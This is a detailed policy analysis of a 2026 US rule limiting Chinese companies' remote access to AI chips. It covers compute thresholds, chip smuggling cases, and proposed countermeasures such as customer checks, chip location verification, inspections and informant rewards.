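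A cluster at the threshold is far too small to train a leading model of 2026, but a tenant could still do a lot with it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported using about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The H800 matches the H100 in computing speed but exchanges data more slowly. A cluster of 760 H100s would provide as many chip-hours in about five months.

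The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold simply by spreading a tenant's servers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, including through digital links. The firm suggests that operators with several sites check whether their sites are linked, and consider separating computing power for D:5 and Macau customers from the rest.

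Descriptions of the rule differ on whether the computing power of two Chinese tenants is added together. BIS's introduction refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the total that a data centre provides to "companies". If the total is what counts, two tenants with 400 H100s each would put an operator over the limit. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how to add up the computing power.

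### Three tenants

The table applies the threshold to three hypothetical tenants, all renting H100s outside the five countries for which the rule adds a separate licence requirement. The training figures use the same 40% assumption.

| Tenant | What it rents | Total TPP | Operations in 90 days | Does remote access require a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osier Labs, with a parent in Shenzhen | 100 servers from Kitahama | 12.7 million | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
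| A software company in Hangzhou | 60 servers from another operator | 7.6 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | No, if the operator has no other tenants of this kind |
| A laboratory in Shanghai | 40 servers from each of five unconnected operators | 25.3 million | Up to 4.9 × 10²⁴ | No, if none of the five has other tenants of this kind |

Osier is just above the threshold at which Kitahama needs a licence to serve it. If Osier gave back six of its hundred servers, Kitahama would not need a licence, and the same training run would take about six days longer.

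The threshold limits how much computing power a tenant has at any one time, but not how much it uses in total, so a small tenant can perform more operations than a large one by renting for longer. If the Hangzhou company kept its 60 servers busy for a year, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice as many as Osier could in 90 days.

The Shanghai laboratory has twice as much computing power as the rule allows without a licence, but each of its operators provides only 5.1 million TPP. If the laboratory connected the five sites over the internet, they would arguably count as linked data centres. But the operators wouldn't know about each other unless the laboratory told them or someone compared their customer lists, as Heim and Egan proposed.

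The chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, so a run spread over five distant sites would be slower than one in a single building. The figure in the table is therefore an upper limit. But an AI developer also has plenty of work that it can divide, such as running small experiments and answering users' questions. The laboratory could do that work at four of the sites and use the fifth for training.

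### Chips for five countries

The second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement doesn't depend on the 12 million threshold or on whether a data centre has Chinese tenants. It also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian operator would need a licence to sell its servers to another Malaysian company. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

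Sellers don't need this licence if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. In return, whoever exports or otherwise transfers the chips must report the transactions. These reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centre, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence for the same chips. When a non-American operator in one of the five countries applies for new chips, BIS can ask about all its tenants, however small. The separate control on remote access matters most for American-owned data centres in these countries, for operators elsewhere and for chips already installed.

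The exception also gives a dishonest buyer a reason to look American. Janford Realtor and Hao Global were both American companies, and prosecutors say that in both cases chips went to China or were meant to go there. A monthly report would have named either company without showing that anything was wrong. The reports will be more useful if BIS compares them with records from the data centres where the chips are supposed to be running.

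### Existing services and the dispute over past ones

Data centres that were already providing a significant volume of computing power to D:5 or Macau companies before BIS published the rule can continue only if they obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Public comments are open until 19 January, so operators probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold. Before the deadline, a tenant could complete another 90-day training run.

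Under the rule, an operator that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants to buy newer chips every year, but much weaker for one that plans to rent out its existing servers until they are obsolete and then close.

Applying for a licence may also be risky, because lawyers, including some at Morrison Foerster, question BIS's account of whether earlier rentals were lawful. An operator that applies will have to tell BIS that it has been serving a Chinese company. If BIS considers that service illegal, it could use the application as evidence against the operator.

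In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the November 2023 licence requirement as covering chips that are "for entities" headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Much may depend on how "for" is interpreted. If an operator bought a hundred servers only because a Chinese tenant had already agreed to rent them all, one could argue that the servers were for the tenant, even though the operator owned them.

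Operators have a good answer in ordinary cases. They can cite BIS's advisory opinions and the 2026 rule's reference to "adding" a control, which would hardly have been necessary if the existing one already covered these rentals. BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which could support either side. The operators' argument is strongest for a data centre with many customers and weaker if a single Chinese tenant chose the machines and paid for them in advance.

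The May 2026 guidance left the question open. It let data centres keep using their chips "until further notice", but only if they were "bona fide" operators whose activities were otherwise consistent with the export rules.

### Reactions, and who will enforce the rule

CyberScoop reported that BIS issued the 132-page rule under a 2018 export control law without first asking for comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan. BIS officials will have to explain the rule to companies and decide on licences under it, and they may find unclear wording harder to resolve than if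 they had drafted it themselves.

Singapore's digital development and trade ministries said they were studying the measure and consulting companies and US authorities, according to EconoTimes. They also wanted to find ways for Singapore businesses to keep "trusted access" to the technology.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply. The government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported that the government was also asking the United States for clarification and investigating alleged re-exports. The Star's *Clearer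 US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and support for companies dealing with the licences.

Two weeks later, Johari told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the American rules because it lacked proper records of who had bought the chips. He asked the United States for the names of the importers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

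His complaint is reasonable for chips that arrived before November 2026. A Malaysian buyer with no Chinese parent generally needed no US licence, so BIS may not have a complete list either. Server makers and distributors probably have the best records. For new chips, BIS will have the licence applications and monthly reports, and it could share the names with Malaysia. But Singapore said it received little American help with its Megaspeed investigation.

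The United States has also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in its export control system. A government that doesn't know who has the chips would find it hard to prove that it isn't tolerating evasion.

The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported on 1 December that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from other countries. If he meant that those investors should get chips without an American licence, he was rejecting the main point of the five-country requirement, which largely spares American companies. Malaysia can't waive a licence that the exporter needs under US law, but it can decide how much to help American investigators.

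Anwar has since told two ministers to meet chipmakers and assess the effects, which could put tens of thousands of jobs at risk. He also raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

Enforcing the rule through inspections alone would be slow. If one team visited one of Malaysia's 117 approved projects each week, it would need more than two years to see them all, although some may not be operating yet. Inspectors could count the chips at each site in a day or two, but to apply the threshold they would also need the leases, the resellers' customer lists and some way of checking who owned each tenant.

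## Would customer checks on compute providers have stopped these cases?

The argument for a legal duty on compute providers to know their customers has four premises:

1. A provider can find out who really uses its machines.
2. It will do so if the law requires it.
3. A customer it turns away cannot easily get the computing power elsewhere.
4. The authorities will act on what providers tell them.

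Providers that can't or won't check their customers never discover the forbidden ones. When a provider does discover one, how much that helps depends on where else the customer can get computing power and whether anyone follows up on the discovery.

### The premises and the record

Providers can usually identify a customer who rents from them directly. In Jakarta and in the Malaysian hard-drive case, the provider knew who the user was without any legal duty to find out. Software can also search company filings for links to restricted organisations. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers this effective for finding concealed owners before a sale, but not for monitoring buyers afterwards. A compute provider can keep monitoring its customers, though it sees little of a user behind a reseller or a bare-metal lease. No filing will reveal a private agreement like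 the one between Mr Ho and Redcliff.

The history of banking suggests that providers will check their customers only if they expect to be penalised for not doing so. In the hard-drive case, the data centre itself suggested that its Chinese client work through a Malaysian company. Under a KYC duty, it could have filled in the required form with the names of the three Malaysian directors. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) see the same incentive among chip companies to do only the legal minimum.

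The threat of losing access to new chips could change that. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* warns that BIS has "almost zero leverage" over a Chinese recipient's security plan once the chips have left the United States. BIS has more leverage over a Malaysian operator that wants newer chips every year, but very little over one that is winding down.

A customer refused by one provider can try many others. Grunewald and Fist found between five and ten mid-sized local cloud companies in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam, or at least 20 in total. If each of 20 providers had a 90% chance of recognising a disguised customer, independently of the others, a customer who tried them all would still have an 88% chance of being accepted by at least one. A customer with a large order has fewer options, because few providers have thousands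 of chips free, and each refusal delays the customer.

The customer may also buy servers instead of renting computing power. Prosecutors say that after Supermicro blocked Megaspeed, someone ordered servers for it through a Japanese company. Some customers can also buy chips legally. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the US decision to sell H200 chips to China helps Chinese AI companies make up for their shortage of computing power in the short term.

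The evidence that authorities will act is the weakest of all. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and listed it in November 2026. Epoch AI also notes that the indictment in the Supermicro case came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1, the alleged front. Part of the problem is capacity. According to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year, on goods of every kind. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for the bureau in fiscal 2027, up from $191 million in 2025. More money would help with staffing, but not with cases that stall for other reasons.

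However, a KYC duty does not have to depend so heavily on the authorities. A provider that only has to report a suspicious customer must wait for an official to respond, while the customer can keep training its model. A law requiring providers to refuse anyone whose owners they cannot verify would let them act the same day. The Megaspeed case is a strong reason to prefer a duty to refuse.

### Matching duties to failures

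The table describes each of the eight recurring failures as if a compute provider had made it, though in most of the cases a chip seller did.

| Failure | Duty that would help most | Duty that would miss it | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the name and not the beneficiary | Ownership check up to the ultimate parent | Identity check, because the company on the contract is real | Fairly sure if filings show the owner, but not if a nominee holds the shares |
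| Trusting the customer's papers | Audit against bank, power or log-in records | Identity check, which collects more papers | Fairly sure |
| Stopping at the first buyer | Duty on resellers to identify their clients | Ownership check on the reseller alone | Moderately sure, since a reseller can lie |
| Checking once | Continuous monitoring | Any check made only at sign-up | Quite sure, because the provider already has usage records |
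| Overlooking an order that does not fit | A question about purpose, followed by monitoring | Ownership check | Moderately sure, since honest start-ups also place odd orders |
| Insiders or incentives against asking | Audit by an outsider | Any check left to the sales staff | Unsure, since insiders can prepare for auditors |
| No legal duty to ask | Ownership check combined with a licence requirement | Reporting, if serving the customer stays legal | Very sure if the user signs in its own name |
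| An authority that did not act | None, though a duty to refuse would limit the harm | Reporting | Very sure that another report to the same officials would have added little |

The result is clearest for Jakarta, where INF Tech signed the contract in its own name, so Indosat would have learned nothing new from an identity check. No rule then barred Indosat from serving INF without a licence. The 2,304 chips have a combined TPP of about 92 million, more than seven times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so Indosat would now need a licence, which BIS might still grant.

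In the case of the Malaysian hard drives, an ownership check would have worked only if whoever carried it out was honest. An outside auditor could have asked who owned the offshore holding company behind the tenant, or compared the tenant's staff list with the names of the engineers who visited the building. We can only guess whether the auditor would have done so, particularly since the client and the data centre chose the arrangement to avoid scrutiny.

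Customer checks would have missed most of the Chinese universities' cloud accounts. A rule requiring resellers to identify their customers would have put Shenzhen University on record as the customer behind Yunda Technology, but the sums paid for little more than a single server, far below the current threshold. The tender for 500 eight-chip servers was much larger, with 4,000 A100s and a combined TPP of about 20 million. If those servers were outside China, which the documents don't establish, the same rule would have given an overseas provider the name of the institute behind the order.

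### Chips that never reach a provider, and providers that are fronts

Most of the known cases involve no tenant. The dies that TSMC made for Sophgo went into Huawei's processors, and the servers that Company-1 ordered allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes. Janford Realtor and Hao Global dealt in hardware. Perfect KYC at every data centre outside China would not have stopped any of these cases. According to Caro, Jensen Huang testified in December that there were "sources of leakages" along the supply chain. Checks on tenants apply only after a chip has passed all of those points.

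Effective customer checks at data centres might even increase chip smuggling, because Chinese companies that could no longer rent computing power abroad would have more reason to pay smugglers' premiums. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise in smuggling between 2024 and 2025 to changes in export controls that increased the incentive to smuggle.

Customer checks also fail if the compute provider is itself a front for smugglers. Grunewald and Fist describe a scheme in which smugglers set up a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia, order large numbers of chips, rent some out and send the rest to China. In their model, the front diverts between 40% and 99% of its chips. They expect a front that diverts a large share to be detectable through its low power use, few customers and lack of maintenance requests.

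A more patient front company would be hard to catch through customer records. Suppose it buys 10,000 chips, sends 6,000 to China and rents 4,000 to local companies. Its KYC files are complete and every tenant is genuine. It bills for only 40% of the chip-hours that 10,000 chips could provide, but an honest company that had overestimated demand might do the same. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out where the other 6,000 chips are.

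### Checking where the chips are

The leading proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip must be no more than 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. A slow reply is only weak evidence that a chip is far away, since an indirect or congested connection can also cause one. The method therefore lets an honest owner prove that a chip is near a trusted server, and gives investigators a list of chips whose owners have not done so.

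The strongest evidence comes from a study by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which one of them explained to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* They compared inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and automatic location methods, including satellite positioning. Only physical inspections and timed replies met their requirements of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than ten million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. That makes the ranking fairly robust to the assumed costs, though all the scenarios share one model. The researchers also say the method has serious limitations.

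Location verification looks cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the setup cost at under $1 million. Prototypes already run on H100 chips, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the idea. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet uses something similar to track AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. But Alphabet owns and runs the machines it tracks, while a smuggler would have strong reason to interfere with the tracking.

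Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key that identifies it. A computer in Singapore could then use that key to answer location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by small quirks in its hardware instead, and their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. Nobody has shown that it works for hundreds of thousands of chips that age, heat up and receive new software.

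In the Supermicro case, location checks would probably have helped more than visits did, because a replica server cannot sign a reply. Grunewald and Fist suggest requiring the first check within a month of shipping. A check at that point would have come too late for many of the servers that allegedly left in spring 2025, but it could have stopped later orders. Location checks would also have required owners to account for the roughly 50,000 chips that NVIDIA did not find at Megaspeed's sites. Avellar cautions that the checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so a buyer could claim for some time that the chips were still in their boxes.

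Location checks do not identify the user. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. INF Tech's chips in Jakarta would have passed every location check. The article's objection is correct, but it is a reason to combine location checks with KYC, since each covers what the other misses.

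#### NVIDIA's position

NVIDIA has publicly objected on security grounds, calling hardware tracking and disabling features a "gift to hackers" in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes a similar argument about location checks alone. Any added software can contain a flaw, but a location check that answers a timed message is a much smaller risk than a feature that lets an outsider switch a chip off. Grunewald and Fist say the timed-message method would give the chip's designer no access to other data.

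NVIDIA was also worried about its sales in China. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over claims that it could track and remotely disable its chips, and Fortune (2025) noted that any safety concern in Beijing could endanger H20 sales there.

NVIDIA seems to have been less doubtful in private. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a sponsor of the legislation, says the company's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to an MIT Technology Review interview relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips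 are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Customers choose whether to use it, so it won't find chips whose owners are hiding them.

#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would turn some of this into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on FastDemocracy, a bill tracker. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the Supermicro indictment, a week before the vote, had given the bill new urgency. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

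Supporters have since tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. According to a July article reproduced in *Tech* (Senator Banks's office, 2026), the Senate version would include it with two other chip bills. In mid-November, negotiators were still at work and expected to release a final text in December. The Act is not yet law.

Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not lead to any timed replies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Either location software or periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for the visit. That is a fair reading of the quoted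 words, and the dummy servers are a good reason to take it seriously. Commerce could still require unannounced visits when it writes the detailed rules.

### Inspections and a register of owners

Unannounced inspections work even if someone has stolen a chip's key, because an inspector can read the serial numbers stored in the hardware and match them to the supplier's records. Grunewald proposes that importers hire BIS-approved private auditors to make random visits. He estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a given chip within six months. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

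That works out at about $3,000 a visit, which seems low for an engineer's flight and time. At $10,000 a visit, the yearly cost would be $8.4 million, still less than 0.02% of the purchase price. The number of sites matters more than the cost of each visit. A site needs an average of about three random visits every six months to have a 95% chance of getting at least one. Seventy visits a month would provide that for only about 140 sites, so the estimate seems to be based on the assumption that most chips are in large data centres. Finding chips spread over thousands of small server rooms would cost far more.

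The main objection is that the importer would be paying its own auditor. An auditor who finds problems may lose the client to one who finds fewer. BIS could penalise auditors who fail to carry out their approved plans, but only if it detected the failure. If BIS assigned auditors at random, they would have much less incentive to be lenient.

Inspectors also need to know which chips should be where. Grunewald and Fist propose a register to track this. Companies would notify BIS when more than 100 restricted chips changed owner or location within three months and the change involved a foreign company or place. The old owner would report each chip's serial number and the new owner's name and address by the end of the following month. Malaysia has already asked Washington for records of this kind.

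The proposal borrows from an existing reporting rule for thermal imaging cameras, and it predicts a small cost because large sellers already track most of this information. A smuggler can report a false address or nothing at all, but a false entry gives inspectors an address to check, and prosecutors can prove a false report more easily than a conspiracy. The register's draft definition of an ownership change excludes leases, which leaves a gap for compute providers. If a Malaysian company leased 2,000 chips to a Chinese tenant without moving them, nobody would have to report it.

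### Sharing the names of refused customers

A shared list of refused customers would have let Supermicro warn other suppliers about Megaspeed months before NVIDIA dropped it. No such list exists for chips or computing power, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would work. Running one should cost little, since companies would be sharing decisions they had already made.

A list of company names would not have caught the Japanese company that allegedly ordered for Megaspeed. The list would have to include directors, owners and sources of payment, so that a new company with an already listed director produced a match. This would make errors more harmful, since one supplier's mistaken suspicion could cut an honest business off from every provider. Competitors who agree on whom to refuse may also breach antitrust law. It would be safer for companies to report refusals to BIS, which would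 tell other suppliers to ask further questions rather than refuse automatically. This again relies on BIS to pass warnings on promptly.

### Rewards and liability

Insiders can reveal fraud that outsiders would not find. Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip, and several Cadence employees knew for years who the customer was. Grunewald and Fist want rewards modelled on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays informants between 10% and 30% of the penalty. At those rates, an employee who reported the $140 million Cadence case would have received $14 million to $42 million, far more than most sales commissions.

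The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 informants. Grunewald and Fist infer from that sum and the reward rates that informants aided cases with $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. Some of those cases would have succeeded anyway, so the figures overstate what the rewards achieved. The penalties cover the programme's costs.

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would set up such rewards for export violations. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The bill's co-sponsor, Mike Rounds, said he hoped to get it through the House (Senator Warner's office, 2026).

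The usual objection is that large rewards attract worthless tips. Grunewald and Fist suggest paying only for violations of at least $1 million, which would discourage trivial ones. A more serious problem is that a tip achieves nothing if the investigation stalls. They therefore also recommend letting people sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Under a similar law on fraud against the government, such suits made up about 70% of cases in fiscal 2022 and about 90% of the $2.2 billion recovered. An informant in a case like Megaspeed's could then have gone to court without waiting for the Commerce Department. However, companies might have to defend weak suits brought by people hoping for a settlement.

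Congress or BIS could also penalise sellers without proving what they knew. BIS can already impose some civil penalties on this basis but is reportedly reluctant to, according to Grunewald and Fist. For indirect sales, whether a seller needs a licence often depends on what it knows, so the rules would have to change. The Senate staff who studied chips in Russian weapons recommended a milder version, in which BIS would charge companies with "knowing" violations if they failed to investigate red flags and the chips were then diverted.

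A rough calculation suggests that strict liability would give a seller reason to check its customers even if it could not tell which orders were bad. Suppose one in twenty of a distributor's orders ends up with a forbidden buyer, BIS discovers a quarter of these, and the fine is twice the order's value, the usual legal maximum. The expected fine is then 2.5% of sales, or $1.25 million on a $50 million order, far more than the cost of a $10,000 site visit.

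But the seller would also pay when a skilled fraudster deceived it. It might respond by refusing every new company from Southeast Asia, much as many company-formation agents came to refuse customers instead of checking them. A defence for sellers that had made specified checks would reduce this danger. This would be close to a KYC duty on chip sellers, which would cover the smuggling cases that a duty on compute providers misses.

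### One order under two schemes

Kestrel Quay, an invented company, registered in Singapore three weeks ago. It asks to rent 2,000 H100 GPUs for 90 days from Kitahama Hosting, the hypothetical operator in Osaka, on behalf of a client it will not name. The client is an AI developer headquartered in Hangzhou. At $2 per chip-hour, the order is worth about $8.6 million. The chips' combined TPP is nearly 32 million, so Kitahama would need a licence to serve this client knowingly.

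| Stage | Weak scheme | Strong scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Kitahama collects a director's passport and a register extract, both genuine | Kitahama also asks for the client's name, owners and ultimate parent, and will not go ahead without them |
| Client's identity | Kestrel Quay signs a statement that the client is not Chinese | Kitahama sees the client's contract and bank records of who is paying, and speaks to the client itself |
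| First weeks | Nobody looks | Kitahama issues the log-ins and compares their use with the client's staff and stated purpose |
| Later | Kestrel Quay signs the same statement again when it renews | An outside auditor picks large customers at random and repeats the checks |
| After a refusal | Kitahama tells nobody | Kitahama reports the directors and the source of payment, and other providers receive a warning |

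Under the weak scheme, Kestrel Quay would probably pass within days. Every document is genuine except the statement about the client, and nobody checks that statement. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the developer could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, roughly 30% of what outsiders estimate was used to train GPT-4. Kitahama would be taking a legal risk, because an unnamed client is an obvious red flag and BIS now expects data centres to look for Chinese ownership.

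Under the strong scheme, Kestrel Quay gets no chips if it keeps its promise of secrecy. If it names the developer, Kitahama finds the headquarters in Hangzhou and has to apply for a licence.

The developer could also lie more convincingly by paying a small robotics company in Jakarta to pose as the client. The company would be real, have Indonesian owners and confirm the order by telephone. Kitahama's best chance is to notice that a firm of 30 people is apparently spending $8.6 million on computing, and to ask where the money comes from. A developer that funds the company in advance and connects through Jakarta might satisfy Kitahama on that point too. If Kitahama discovers the deception after two weeks, it can still prevent about 84% of the planned work. The strong scheme would very likely stop a careless version of this order, but nobody has the data to say how often it would stop one disguised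 this well.

Like the hypothetical laboratory in Shanghai, a developer that was refused could split its order among several unconnected operators and stay below the threshold at each.

Kestrel Quay could also order 250 eight-chip servers for delivery to a warehouse in Singapore. If a small American company took delivery and the seller believed that company was the real user, the seller could treat the sale as exempt from the new licence requirement for Singapore. Kitahama would never hear of the order, and finding the servers would depend on someone reading their serial numbers or measuring how long they took to reply.
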